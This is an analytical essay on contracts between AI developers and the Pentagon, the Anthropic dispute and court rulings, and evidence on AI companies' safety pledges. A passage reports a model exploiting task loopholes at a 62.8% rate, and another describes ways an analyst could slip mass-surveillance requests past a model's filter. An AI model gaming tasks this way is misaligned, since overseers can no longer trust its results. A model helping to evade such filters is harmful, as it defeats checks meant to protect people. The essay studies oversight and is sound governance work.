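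Secrecy would also make it hard for a supplier to act on a suspicion. Astral Codex Ten's *The Pentagon Threatens Anthropic* argues that waiting for an illegal request and then challenging it in court wouldn't work, because nearly everything about the request would probably be classified.

Contractors add a layer between the supplier and the user. From March 2025, the Pentagon used Claude Gov through the platforms of Anthropic's partners, and those partners agreed to Anthropic's usage policy. If a military analyst broke the policy, Anthropic might have had to complain to the partner. Asking about use was also risky. An Anthropic executive commented to a software vendor about Claude's use in a military operation, and Emil Michael, the Pentagon undersecretary, later cited the comment as evidence of a "hostile posture". The court's record doesn't establish what concerned the executive, and Amodei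 had told the Pentagon that Anthropic had no objection to that use. A contract could prevent such disputes by naming an official whom the supplier may ask about use and stating that asking is not a breach.

Even a supplier that could see everything a government did with its model might disagree with the government about whether a use was allowed. *A Tale of Three Contracts* (Zvi, 2026) points out that "domestic mass surveillance" is not a standard term in American law. An official could truthfully call a program lawful even if it breached the contract.

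### What Anthropic and the Pentagon were negotiating

The two-year contract of July 2025 is not public, but court documents describe much of it. Anthropic's *Complaint for Declaratory and Injunctive Relief* (2026) describes the work as finding uses for Claude in the department and eventually designing a prototype. The military's version of the usage policy was looser than the one for ordinary customers. By January 2026 it allowed offensive cyber operations and the analysis of foreign intelligence. It had always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, meaning the use of weapons that kill without human oversight.

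In the fall of 2025, Anthropic and the Pentagon began discussing a version of Claude for the Pentagon's own AI platform. The Pentagon asked Anthropic to drop its usage policy and let the department, its contractors and its subcontractors use Claude "for all lawful uses". According to Anthropic, the Pentagon later extended the demand to every current and future deployment. Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept the two on surveillance and weapons. Axios' *Pentagon threatens to cut off Anthropic in AI safeguards dispute* (2026) reported that the Pentagon wanted the same "all lawful purposes" terms from four leading developers.

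Anthropic gave different reasons for the two limits. It had never trained or tested Claude for autonomous killing and didn't believe Claude could do it reliably. On surveillance, it argued mainly that AI makes possible what "existing law was not written to address". It also worried that Claude might collect more information about Americans than the user intended.

Amodei and Michael exchanged emails and draft wording from 4 December. Early in the talks, Amodei's answer to a hypothetical question about hypersonic missiles flying toward the United States had outraged Michael, according to *Pentagon’s Anthropic feud deepened after tense exchange over missile attacks* (Albergotti, 2026). Michael later said in a court declaration that, at a meeting on 4 December, Anthropic's leaders told him the Pentagon would have to call them in real time for an exception to either limit. The court found no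 evidence that Anthropic had sought any role in operations beyond the usage policy itself. If Anthropic did propose requiring a phone call, the term was poorly suited to an emergency. The parties could have listed missile defense as a permitted use, or let the Pentagon act first and report the exception within a few days.

On 15 January, Amodei sent Michael a detailed explanation of Anthropic's proposed limits, which he said were based on the company's knowledge of how its models behave and fail. A month later, he wrote in an email that "some of our intent may have gotten lost" in the legal drafting (Internal Tech Emails, *Anthropic and Dario Amodei*, 2026). The correspondence became public at the end of June. *Anthropic – Pentagon emails reveal the real fight* (Constantin, 2026) quotes Michael's phrases "just not workable" and "one more chance", and Amodei's reply that American law permits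 some domestic surveillance.

The Pentagon offered to promise human oversight and the ability to override or disable the AI system "as appropriate", and some of the argument was over that phrase. According to Zvi, Anthropic's lawyers thought it would let the department avoid the restriction whenever it judged oversight inappropriate. The Pentagon may have had a sensible reason for the phrase, since an enemy could exploit an override switch. A narrower exception for that danger would have met the Pentagon's need without making the whole promise optional.

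Secretary of War Pete Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February. According to an Anthropic executive's undisputed account, Hegseth praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called the company's concerns "understandable". He said the Pentagon had many other suppliers, none of which would ever hold "any veto power" over it. He gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept all lawful uses. If it refused, he would designate it a supply chain risk and bar it from defense work, or perhaps use the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without the limits.

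### What OpenAI has published

OpenAI reached its own agreement with the Pentagon that week, for use on classified systems, and the parties added to the contract on 2 March. *Our agreement with the Department of War* (OpenAI, 2026) contains extracts from the contract and OpenAI's account of how the deal works. The table separates the contract wording from OpenAI's account.

| Subject | Published contract wording | OpenAI's description |
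|---|---|---|
| General rule | "All lawful purposes", consistent with law, operational requirements and safety protocols | Three "red lines": mass domestic surveillance, directing autonomous weapons, and high-stakes automated decisions |
| Weapons | No independent direction of autonomous weapons where "law, regulation, or Department policy requires human control" | The deal cannot lead to autonomous weapons powered by OpenAI's models |
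| Surveillance | No "unconstrained monitoring" of Americans' private information; since 2 March, no intentional domestic surveillance, including with bought personal data | Intelligence agencies such as the NSA would need a new agreement |
| Where the model runs | None | Only in the cloud, with safeguards that OpenAI runs and updates |
| Who can observe it | None | OpenAI engineers and safety researchers with security clearances, "in the loop" |
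| Checking compliance | None | OpenAI can "independently verify" that nobody crosses the red lines |
| Later changes in law | Dates the Pentagon's weapons directive to January 2023 | Today's standards on weapons and surveillance keep applying |
| Breach | None | OpenAI could terminate the contract |

Every term that would help OpenAI check on the Pentagon is in the right-hand column. The full contract may contain matching clauses, but the only evidence outsiders have of them is OpenAI's own statements.

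Running the model in the cloud lets OpenAI's software examine each request, which should be an advantage over Anthropic's arrangement. Claude Gov also had monitoring software, but Anthropic couldn't see the results. OpenAI hasn't disclosed who receives its software's alerts, whether its cleared staff can read the prompts that triggered them, or whom those staff may tell.

OpenAI also argues that fully autonomous weapons would need a model running on the weapon itself, which the deal doesn't provide. This argument is convincing for a drone that has lost its radio link, but less so for one that stays connected to a data center.

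Critics attacked the wording as soon as OpenAI released it. Zvi argued in *Secretary of War Tweets That Anthropic is Now a Supply Chain Risk* that it offered almost no protection, and asked whether the Pentagon could use OpenAI's models to analyze commercially available data at scale. The additions of 2 March partly answer him, since they explicitly cover "commercially acquired personal or identifiable information". But they still prohibit only "intentional" surveillance and "deliberate" tracking. If the Pentagon analyzed a foreign dataset that happened to include a million Americans, it could argue that it hadn't deliberately tracked any of them.

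OpenAI responds that critics should judge the contract together with existing law, its technical safeguards and its staff. It also says the Pentagon regards mass domestic surveillance as illegal and had no plans for it. OpenAI says the contract holds the Pentagon to the current rules even if the government later changes them. The published wording supports this best for the weapons directive, which it cites by date. Elsewhere it refers to "applicable" law and directives, which could mean whichever are in force at the time.

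### Four checks on one kind of surveillance

Suppose the Pentagon buys location records for ten million American phones from a data broker. It asks a model to work out whose phones were near certain political meetings, then match them with purchased browsing histories. Amodei said this kind of bulk analysis "isn't illegal; it was just never useful before the era of AI", according to Versolexis' *Full interview Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei on Pentagon feud*. According to Zvi, bulk data on Americans was the point on which the Pentagon wouldn't compromise late in its talks with Anthropic.

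The supplier could rely on existing law and on inspectors general, who investigate federal departments from within and have clearances and legal powers that a supplier lacks. But if Amodei is right about the law, an inspector could examine every record and correctly report that the analysis was legal, even though it would breach Anthropic's contract and probably, since 2 March, OpenAI's. Inspectors general also have no duty to report to a supplier, and the president can remove them.

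Even where the law restricts surveillance, a supplier may not hear about violations. In March 2026, the court that oversees foreign intelligence surveillance objected to search filters that let analysts retrieve Americans' intercepted messages without the required approvals or records. The court let the surveillance continue for another year, and its ruling was still secret in October, after the administration's own deadline for releasing it, according to Drudge Retort's *US Government Hiding Secret Court Ruling About How It Spies on Americans*. The judges caught the problem, but if a company's model had run the searches, the company would have learned nothing from the secret ruling. Patel (2026) argues in *AI and Warrantless Foreign Intelligence Surveillance* that language models are also eroding the rules that protect Americans in such programs.

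Technical limits could work sooner, by refusing or flagging requests as they arrive. A filter would probably detect a table of ten million phone locations. It would be less reliable if an analyst removed the column headings, sent the records in small batches, or asked the model for a program to run elsewhere on the data. Strict filters also block legitimate work. In 2025 the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention used the ordinary commercial version of Claude, which refused some of the agency's prompts until Anthropic and its partners fixed the problem.

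False alarms would also be a burden, as with any test for rare breaches. If 100 sessions in a million broke the limit, a filter that catches 90% of breaches and wrongly flags 1% of other sessions would raise about 10,000 alarms. Someone with a security clearance would have to review them, and fewer than one in 100 would be real.

Cleared employees of the supplier could check how the government uses the model. An engineer who sees an analyst's query about location records can ask where the records came from and what the analyst wants to know, which no filter can do. Zvi wrote that Anthropic had engineers who could monitor queries, but the court accepted unrebutted evidence that Anthropic cannot view the Pentagon's prompts, so working on site evidently doesn't guarantee access to them. Unlike evaluators embedded at a developer, cleared staff may be unable to tell their own chief executive what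 they saw, and the government can withdraw their clearances. The contract should therefore name a cleared executive and a cleared lawyer at the supplier who may receive their reports.

An audit after the fact depends less on catching the request as it happens. The auditor could start with the Pentagon's purchases of personal data, which leave invoices and payments, and trace each dataset to find out whether anyone gave it to the model. There should be far fewer purchases than prompts, so the auditor could check all of them. For the location data, the supplier might ask for these terms:

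> The Department will not use the model, directly or through a contractor, to analyze the location records of more than 1,000 people in the United States without a court's approval. The same limit applies to using the model to write software for that analysis. The Department will log each dataset of personal records that it or a contractor gives the model, and keep the logs and prompts for three years. Twice a year, a cleared auditor accepted by both sides will trace every purchase of personal data through those logs and prompts. The auditor will tell both sides, in an unclassified statement, that the Department complied, that it did not, or that the auditor could not tell.

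The numbers are illustrative. The clause omits the words "mass" and "surveillance" so that an auditor wouldn't have to decide what they mean. It covers contractors because otherwise the Pentagon could comply while a contractor ran the analysis. A one-line statement of noncompliance would disclose very little about a secret program, though the Pentagon might object that it would reveal one. An audit would also leave commanders free to act, since nobody would have to approve an operation beforehand.

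The main weakness of audits is delay. If the Pentagon used a model to identify everyone at a series of meetings, an auditor might not find the analysis until six months later. Audits therefore work best alongside a filter that can stop the most obvious cases. They also need the government's consent, and the contract wording that OpenAI has published doesn't provide for an audit.

### Federal purchasing rules

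On 9 January 2026, Hegseth ordered officials to put "any lawful use" wording into every Pentagon contract for AI services within 180 days, by 8 July. Read literally, the order rules out any limit stricter than the law, but OpenAI's March additions suggest that the Pentagon is more flexible in practice. They ban surveillance with bought data "for the avoidance of doubt", as though they were only clarifying the law, so the Pentagon could accept them without admitting an exception. A supplier that wants a similar limit may do better to present it as a clarification than to ask for a "restriction".

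A supplier that relies on limits built into its model should negotiate the rights to modify it at the same time, because a customer that can retrain the model can also train away its refusals. *When Deft Hands Are Needed* (Trope, 2026) describes the Pentagon's August 2025 guide for officials who buy AI systems. The department wants enough intellectual property rights to change and upgrade military AI with or without the supplier's participation, which is understandable for equipment that has to meet new threats.

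Federal contracts commonly let government auditors examine a supplier's records, but a supplier that wants to examine the government's records of how it uses a model should ask for its own clause. Congress may make such a request safer. *Dispatch from Anthropic v. Department of War Summary Judgment* (2026) reports that next year's defense bill would stop the Pentagon from designating an American company a supply chain risk for declining contract terms.

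### Who should set the limits?

The Pentagon argues that elected governments answer for the use of force. Voters can remove a president and Congress can change the law, but neither can replace Anthropic's chief executive. Michael argued that a company can't sell AI to the department and then stop it from doing the department's work, according to Fortune's *Emil Michael, the Silicon Valley exec turned Trump official* (2026). His worry about dependence is a practical reason for the same view. *Top Pentagon official recalls the 'whoa moment'* (Ma, 2026) describes defense leaders' alarm at the risk of losing access to Anthropic. A limit set by the only supplier on classified networks can work much like a veto, even if the supplier considers it a condition of sale.

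The supplier can argue that it is responsible for what it sells and knows the product's faults better than the buyer does. For example, a manufacturer can refuse to sell a part for aircraft if it hasn't tested the part for that use. Anthropic never claimed a right to direct operations. In *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*, Amodei (2026) accepted that the department, "not private companies, makes military decisions". He had also repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

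Anthropic's argument is stronger on weapons than on surveillance. Whether Claude can reliably choose targets is a factual question that its developer has the expertise to help answer, and testing could change the answer. A contract could lift the limit on that use once the model passed trials that both sides had agreed on. Anthropic's main objection to mass surveillance is that the law hasn't caught up with the technology, and better performance wouldn't change that. Knowing how a model works gives a company no special authority on that question, which Congress is the right body to settle. Until it does, a supplier can decline to take part, as any seller can.

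The faster the Pentagon can replace the supplier, the less that refusal should worry it. A contract could require the supplier to continue service on the existing terms for six months after either side decides to leave, and to help the Pentagon move to another model. This would protect the Pentagon from a sudden cutoff and let the supplier refuse new uses without disrupting operations already under way.

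## Do such terms improve compliance and trust?

People who ask for stricter terms usually hope that the other side will keep its promises (compliance), that people will believe it does (trust), and that AI will become safer (safety). One of these can rise while another falls. Suppose a developer promises to run ten safety tests before each release but runs only seven in the first year. In the second year it runs all ten, but it staffs them by closing the team that looked for dangers nobody had listed, so compliance rises and safety falls. In the third year it hires a famous auditor and quietly drops two tests, so customers trust it more although it complies less. In the fourth year it reopens the team, finds a serious flaw, fixes it and announces it, which makes the model safer but lowers customers' trust in the company.

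### How AI companies have kept their pledges

*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) provides the most direct evidence on compliance. The researchers scored 16 companies on eight commitments they made to the Biden White House between July 2023 and July 2024. The commitments were too vague to score as written, so the researchers split them into 30 yes-or-no questions, such as whether a company pays outsiders who report flaws. Two researchers separately looked for proof in what each company had published by the end of 2024. They disagreed on nearly a quarter of the 480 answers, which the whole team then settled.

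The average score was 53%. OpenAI got 83%, Anthropic 80% and Google 77%, while Apple, the last to sign, got 13%. Companies did worst on protecting model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, which a thief could copy. The paper gives the average for this commitment as 17% in one place and 23% in another, apparently because Palantir gets zero in one and full marks in the other. Either way, at least ten companies scored zero. The average score for rewarding outsiders who report flaws was 34%. The highest score, 92% for marking AI-generated images and audio, overstates compliance somewhat because companies that made no models of this kind mostly got the points automatically.

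A zero in this study means the researchers found no public proof. The companies had promised public reports under only one of the eight commitments, and a company that guards its weights well has a good reason not to describe how. A company could also earn a point easily. Meta got credit for protecting children because of its partnerships with child-safety groups, even though encryption on its platforms prevents detection of some exploitation. The scores also don't show that the pledges changed anything. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum averaged 74% and the other ten companies 41%, but companies that join a safety body may already have been doing much of what they promised.

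Counts of published tests have the same weakness. The research firm SemiAnalysis reviewed 857 models from nine Chinese developers and found published safety results for 31 (3.6%), according to The Indian Express' *China AI developers publish safety tests for just 3.6% of model releases*. The developers may have tested many of the others privately.

Researchers know less about the Seoul commitments of 2024, which four more companies later joined. The easiest promise to check was to publish a safety framework, and METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* counts twelve companies that have done so. The eight signatories that had not by November 2025 included all three Chinese companies, according to *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025). In its July 2026 *AI Safety Index* (2026), the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit, was still urging two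 signatories, Mistral and Z.ai, to publish a framework.

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scored the twelve frameworks against 65 criteria, giving more credit for "we will" than for "we may consider". Anthropic's framework scored 34%. These scores measure how good the promises are, but there is much less evidence on whether companies keep them. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* attributes the shortage of outside checks partly to how new most frameworks are, how little companies publish, and the lack of standard audits.

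A company can also avoid breaking a commitment by changing it. *Silent Revision* (Zhu, 2026) tracked about 700 commitments through twelve revisions of seven developers' frameworks. When an existing commitment changed in substance, the developer weakened it, removed it or moved it to another document 75% of the time. The developers also added 173 commitments, which partly made up for this. With those included, slightly under half of all changes were for the worse, though this count doesn't measure how valuable each addition was.

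Developers' own summaries often obscured whether a change weakened or strengthened a commitment. A reader could not have identified 64% of the changes from the summary alone, and the summaries did not mention 30% even in general terms. They left 70% of weakened commitments unclear, compared with 52% of strengthened ones. For example, Google DeepMind's threshold for AI that accelerates research had given a doubling of the 2020–2024 pace as an example. The company deleted the number and the dates, and announced that it had "sharpened" its definitions.

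The 30% figure is more reliable than the 64%. Zhu used Claude models for much of the coding, and no other person coded the changes independently. When two other Claude models recoded a sample of the changes, they agreed with Zhu 94% of the time on whether a summary mentioned a change at all, but only 76% of the time on how fully it described the change.

California's SB 53 requires a developer to justify material changes to its framework, and the EU code requires a changelog, but neither requires a list of every changed commitment. Zhu proposes requiring such a list or a marked-up copy of the text. Anthropic published a marked-up copy with one revision that Zhu traced in full. That copy showed all five substantive changes, while the company's written summaries left two of them unclear.

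iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* summarizes independent tests of how models behave, which none of these scores measures. Gray Swan, a safety startup, began publishing the tests in December 2026. Google DeepMind's Gemini 3.8 Flash had a cheating rate of 62.8% on tasks that it could pass by exploiting a loophole, compared with 0.8% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra. Google's newer Gemini 4 models were the best at resisting malicious instructions hidden in material they read. Google's good score on its 2023 pledges doesn't contradict the cheating result, because those pledges didn't cover this kind of cheating. Gray Swan says it controls its own findings, but its co-founder Zico Kolter also chairs OpenAI's safety committee, so someone else needs to confirm the comparison with OpenAI.

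### Why parties break their promises

Scholars of international law have long disagreed about what a good compliance record means. The legal scholars Abram and Antonia Chayes argued in the 1990s that states mostly keep their treaties without much threat of punishment. In their view, a breach is "not necessarily, perhaps not even usually, the result of deliberate defiance". It more often happens because the text is ambiguous, the state lacks the means to comply, or circumstances change beyond its control. They argued that punishing such breaches is unfair and can start a cycle of retaliation. They preferred to settle what the text means, give technical or financial help, and make each side's conduct more visible.

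Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996), in *Is the good news about compliance good news about cooperation?*, accept that compliance is usually high but argue that states can achieve this by signing treaties that ask little of them. They imagine a school board member whose district has cut orchestra rehearsals by 75%. She finds that its orchestras make as few mistakes in concerts as those in a district that made no cuts, and concludes that rehearsals are useless, although her orchestras may have switched to easier music.

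Downs and colleagues call the missing measure depth of cooperation, which is how far a treaty makes a state depart from what it would have done anyway. In their model, two countries start with tariffs of 100%, and each is tempted to cheat on an agreed cut. As the cut gets deeper, the temptation grows faster than the treaty's benefit. To sustain a 5% cut, a country has to punish cheating for two periods. Even permanent punishment can't sustain a cut of more than about 37%.

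Some historical evidence supports their argument. The SALT II treaty between the United States and the Soviet Union limited launchers but allowed nuclear weapons to increase by 50–70%. Most of the reduction in ozone-destroying chemicals came before countries ratified the Montreal Protocol. When trade rules became more demanding in the 1990s, governments also made retaliation against violators nearly automatic. Exceptions include the large arms cuts at the end of the Cold War, which had no strong enforcement. Downs and colleagues reply that the Soviet collapse makes it hard to know how much those treaties changed states' behavior. This is a general problem with their theory, because nobody can observe what a state would have done without the treaty.

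The White House pledges offer a rough test of the two accounts. If Downs and colleagues are right, companies should do best on promises that require no sacrifice. All 16 companies reported what their models can do, which also helps advertise them. Only two shared non-public information with the government, and only two tested for every risk on the list. But no company got the point for helping citizens understand AI, although doing so takes little effort. The Chayeses' explanation fits that failure better, because nobody could know what the promise required.

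Promises to stop work probably demand more of AI companies than any others they have made. The Future of Life Institute found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped pledges to pause unilaterally if their models approached certain red lines. Some now make a pause depend on what competitors do. The Chayeses could attribute the weakened pledges to a change in circumstances beyond a company's control, while Downs and colleagues could say that the gain from breaking the promise had outgrown any penalty. Both would expect unilateral pledges to be fragile, and both accounts suggest binding competitors to the same terms.

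Drafters should ask what the developer would have done without the clause. The December deadline for engaging an auditor, for example, required almost no change from OpenAI but may require a lot from a company that has never given outsiders access. A high compliance rate on that item would be weak evidence that voluntary terms work. A clause needs a larger remedy the more it requires a developer to change what it would otherwise do.

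### Does checking damage trust?

A common worry is that inspections and penalties insult an honest partner. Falk and Kosfeld (2006), in *The Hidden Costs of Control*, tested this with a game in which one player, the agent, decides how much to do for another, the principal, who may first impose a minimum. Most agents did less when the principal imposed one, and most of those who reacted badly said they took it as a sign of distrust. *Distrust* (Falk and Kosfeld, 2004), an earlier version of the paper, reports that most principals imposed no minimum, which suggests they expected this reaction.

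The principal's earnings did not simply rise or fall as control increased. Suppose, for example, that six people in ten would give 30 units of effort without any control and the other four would give nothing, for an average of 18. A minimum of 5 makes the four give 5, but if the six take offense and cut back to 15, the average falls to 11. A minimum of 20 makes everyone give at least 20. A weak check can therefore be worse than either a strong check or none, because people who were willing to contribute give less and the others add only a little.

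Later experiments have had mixed results. Schmelz and Ziegelmeyer (2020) report that the share of people who dislike control has varied between laboratories in different countries, and that in some studies the benefits of control may outweigh its hidden drawbacks. They suggest that the institutions people are used to may explain the difference.

Binding contracts can also weaken trust by giving people another explanation for their partners' cooperation. In experiments published in 2002, Malhotra and Murnighan found that people whose partners cooperated under a binding contract credited the contract. Magee explains in *Doing Away with Lawyers* that a nonbinding promise lets each side infer that the other means well.

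Suppose half of all developers are conscientious. Under a voluntary promise, 90% of the conscientious ones comply and 30% of the others do. That means 60% of all developers comply, and anyone who sees a developer comply can be 75% sure that it is conscientious. Now suppose heavy penalties raise compliance to 99% among the conscientious developers and 90% among the others. Nearly 95% of all developers now comply, but an observer who sees one comply can be only 52% sure that it is conscientious. This matters mainly for conduct the drafters forgot to cover, such as work on a new kind of model, because there the public has only the developer's character to rely on.

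Poppo and Zenger studied companies that buy information services and reached a more favorable conclusion about contracts. Detailed contracts and close, cooperative relationships tended to occur together, and WashU's *Empirical research shows contracts form the basis for trust in business relationships* presents this result as a challenge to the view that contracts drive out trust. A written contract can help partners by making clear who does what. But the data can't rule out the reverse, that companies that already trust each other put more effort into their contracts.

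The findings differ partly because the studies examine different situations. In Kosfeld and Falk's game, one side imposes a limit that only restricts the other. The companies in Poppo and Zenger's data negotiated their terms, expected to keep working together, and used the contract to coordinate as well as to control. Bartling, Fehr and colleagues (2026) offer a way to reconcile the findings, which is that trust and enforcement can each make the other more useful. In their laboratory market, better enforcement greatly increased the gains from trade when trust was already high, and greater trust helped only when enforcement was available.

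Promises that nobody can enforce seem to help too. In *Norms and Contracting* (Kessler and Leider, 2011), people could agree on simple contracts before playing one of four games. The most effective contract in every game included a "handshake", an unenforceable promise to do what was best for both players. In three of the games, the handshake alone did at least as well as any other contract. In *After the deal* (Mislin, Campagna and Bottom), people negotiated an employment contract, and both informal talk and adequate contingent terms made them carry it out more vigorously.

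These findings apply only partly to AI developers and governments. Players in a laboratory risk a few dollars and can act on annoyance. Annoyance will rarely decide what a developer does, because it might gain hundreds of millions of dollars from skipping a test and its directors answer to investors. The Gujarat experiment provides better evidence on companies. In it, stricter terms for auditors made their reports more honest and reduced pollution at the dirtiest plants.

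The people who carry out agreements between organizations can take offense. Emil Michael treated an Anthropic executive's comment about a military operation as a sign of hostility, and engineers who feel accused may do only the minimum to help an evaluator. Inspecting every company on the same schedule should make offense less likely, because a routine check isn't a sign of suspicion.

The experiments also cover only part of what trust means. Schilke and Schweitzer point out in *A Review of Experimental Research on Organizational Trust* that theorists treat trust as having several parts, including belief in a partner's ability, while experiments have mostly studied a narrower idea centered on goodwill. Ability may matter more than goodwill for AI. For example, OpenAI's monitors failed to run in July 2026, and would have failed even if the company had the best intentions.

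### When inspection reveals too much

Even partners who want an agreement may be unable to accept the inspections it needs. *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman, 2019) argues that this is the main obstacle to limiting weapons. Inspectors who enter a base to look for banned missiles also learn how to attack the base. Inspections thorough enough to prevent cheating may therefore give the inspecting side an advantage worth breaking the agreement for, while weaker inspections would let the other side cheat.

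Their model has one state that might arm and another that monitors it. Leaving out the discounting of future gains, the first state will not cheat in secret if

[λ + τ(1 − λ)] × S ≥ λ × G − k.

Here λ is the chance that an attempt to arm succeeds in a given period, and τ is the chance that monitoring detects an attempt that hasn't yet succeeded. *S* is the largest reward the agreement can offer for complying, *G* is the gain from arming successfully, and *k* is the cost of trying. The left side is the reward a cheater can expect to lose, since a successful attempt becomes visible anyway.

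With illustrative values of λ = 0.2, *S* = 100, *G* = 400 and *k* = 10, the transparency requirement is that monitoring detects at least 62.5% of attempts. The security requirement sets a maximum, beyond which the monitoring state would rather exploit what it has learned than keep the agreement. If that maximum is 50%, no agreement is possible, but if it is 80%, any level between 62.5% and 80% will do. If transparency didn't threaten security, the two states could always find a workable agreement, however tempting it was to cheat.

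Coe and Vaynman find the conflict in Iraq's dealings with inspectors, in Europe between the world wars and in the Cold War. The arms races in these three settings account for almost 40% of the world's military spending over two centuries. The cases fit the theory well, but Coe and Vaynman chose them and had to infer from documents how dangerous leaders thought inspections were.

Verification conflicts most with secrecy when the banned activity is small, quick, easy to confuse with a permitted one, and close to other secrets. Producing material for nuclear bombs requires large plants that inspectors can find. Governments can turn that material into weapons at many military bases, and the work looks like ordinary explosives testing, so checking it requires much more intrusive inspections. Much of AI development resembles this second case. A log that shows whether a monitor was running may also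 reveal how a company trains its models, and a log of military prompts may reveal an operation.

Negotiators can ease the conflict by choosing evidence that doesn't expose secrets. Chip-hours show that a training run took place without revealing the method, and invoices show that an army bought personal data without revealing what it was looking for. Negotiators can also choose an inspector who isn't a rival. In Coe and Vaynman's account, the inspecting state is a rival that would benefit from what it learns, whereas a nonprofit evaluator doesn't sell models. And a court can punish an evaluator for leaking a company's secrets, which no court could have done to a superpower. The conflict should therefore be milder between a developer and an independent evaluator than between two armed states.

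The risk that a developer's disclosures will be used against it is harder to avoid when the government is the verifier, because the government can also sue, as California did using OpenAI's own count of incidents. A government can't reasonably promise to ignore lawbreaking, but it can promise not to pass what it learns to its purchasing officials or to a competitor.

### A clause that fits the evidence

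The draft below puts these findings into one clause about testing. The numbers are illustrative.

> This agreement is meant to ensure that nobody releases a covered model before looking for serious dangers in it. Each signatory will run the tests in Schedule A before every release and, within 30 days, publish what it did to meet each commitment. If it changes a commitment, it will publish a marked-up copy and a list of every change, stating whether each one strengthens or weakens the commitment. A weaker version will take effect only after 60 days' notice. The verifier will inspect every signatory on the same terms and may use confidential information only to judge compliance or to report a serious danger or a crime. A signatory will have 30 days to repair a first failure, with technical help from the national testing body. A second failure of the same kind within two years will bring the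 penalty in Schedule B.

The listed tests and the public report have the most direct support from research on AI. Wang and colleagues recommend both, after finding that they often couldn't tell what a pledge required or what a company had done about it. Zhu's results support the list of changes. Nobody has tested the 60 days' notice, an extra precaution that would give customers and officials time to object before a company drops a promise.

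The agreement's opening sentence, which serves as a handshake, is supported by evidence from laboratory games. Including it imposes no burden, and it gives signatories something to follow when a new danger isn't listed in Schedule A. The case for inspecting all companies equally rests on a plausible reading of the control experiments rather than a direct test, but equal inspections also mean that no company can complain of being singled out.

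The last two sentences combine both accounts of compliance. If the Chayeses are right about a particular breach, help and a month to repair it should be enough. If the company repeats the breach after the text has been clarified and it has had help, the breach is more likely to be deliberate. Dangerous failures would still require a separate power to suspend a release. The penalties in Schedule B also have to grow with the tests in Schedule A. If the parties add a test that delays each release by a month but don't raise the penalty, they should expect more developers to skip the test.

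## When the parties dispute each other's legitimacy

Suppose a verifier reports that a developer skipped three of its promised safety tests. The developer could dispute the facts by handing over records to show that it ran the tests. Or it could dispute the verifier's legitimacy by saying that the verifier is working for its rivals, that the inspection went beyond the agreement, or that outsiders have no business judging its tests. Test records can't resolve this second kind of dispute because they don't establish who was entitled to ask about the tests.

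Most disputes involve both the facts and the parties' standing, and a party that is losing on the facts has a reason to challenge the other party's standing instead. This tactic is hard to spot because some objections to standing are correct.

### Four common moves

Parties often call the verifier biased, as David Sacks did when he pointed to METR's ties to Anthropic's investors and staff. The best response is usually to have a second verifier repeat the check. If the second verifier finds the same gaps in the monitoring records, the first one's ties no longer matter much.

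A party can also call an inspection a pretext. A developer might claim that officials asking about safety really want trade secrets or material for a lawsuit. This fear has some basis, since California has used OpenAI's own count of incidents against OpenAI in court.

The inspecting side may treat refusal as proof of guilt, but innocent developers may also refuse, to protect their secrets. Suppose, for illustration, that 20% of developers are hiding a breach, and that 90% of those refuse an inspection, as do 30% of the rest. About 43% of the developers that refuse are then hiding something, so a developer that refuses is still more likely to be innocent than guilty. If innocent developers trust the inspector and only 5% of them refuse, the figure rises to 82%. A government that wants refusal to be strong evidence of a breach should therefore offer an inspector that an honest company could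 accept.

Finally, a party can use powers the agreement doesn't cover, and may win the dispute that way without establishing who was right. For example, a government can blacklist a company, and a company can dismiss an employee who talks to its evaluator.

### The Pentagon designates Anthropic

Hegseth had given Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February 2026 to drop its limits on lethal autonomous weapons and mass surveillance of Americans. At 3:47 p.m. that day, President Trump posted an order for every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, with a six-month phase-out for departments such as the Pentagon. About an hour later, Hegseth ordered his department to designate Anthropic a supply chain risk. He said that no company doing business with the military could conduct "any commercial activity" with Anthropic.

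The designation lets the government shut out a supplier whose products could endanger its systems. The government had never before applied it to an American company. On 4 March, Anthropic received two letters making the designation under separate laws, Section 3252 of Title 10 and Section 4713 of Title 41. It sued over both on 9 March, in the federal district court in San Francisco and the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington.

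The Pentagon had based the designation on a memo by Emil Michael, one of its main negotiators with Anthropic. Michael wrote that Anthropic could secretly tamper with Claude, and also complained of the company's "increasingly hostile manner through the press". Anthropic presented evidence that it couldn't alter a model after delivery, and Michael didn't dispute it. Three weeks after the designation, the government's lawyer told the court that the Pentagon was conducting an audit to find out whether any such risk existed. On 4 March, the day after Hegseth signed the designation, Michael had emailed Anthropic's chief executive about their draft contract terms: "I think we are very close here."

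### What the two courts decided

In her *Anthropic vs DoW Preliminary Injunction Ruling* (26 March 2026), Judge Rita Lin accepted that the Pentagon could stop using Claude whenever it liked, but found that the government had probably broken the law by going further.

Lin's main reason was the First Amendment, which bars officials from punishing speech. The government argued that it would have taken none of these measures if Anthropic had accepted its terms. Lin considered that the wrong comparison, because the government had to show that it would have done the same to a company that refused the terms but kept quiet. In that case, she thought, the government would probably just have stopped using Claude. The two limits had applied from the start, and nobody had called them a security risk until Anthropic made the disagreement public.

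She also found that Anthropic didn't fit Section 3252, which covers the risk that an "adversary" may sabotage or subvert a system. That language describes covert acts, and Anthropic had stated its limits openly. The government's lawyer conceded that Hegseth's ban on commercial activity had "absolutely no legal effect at all", but the government wouldn't agree to an order blocking it.

Lin made her decision final on 27 August. *The Pentagon can stop buying Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) reports that she struck down the designation, Hegseth's ban and several agencies' actions against Anthropic, but left the Pentagon free to change suppliers.

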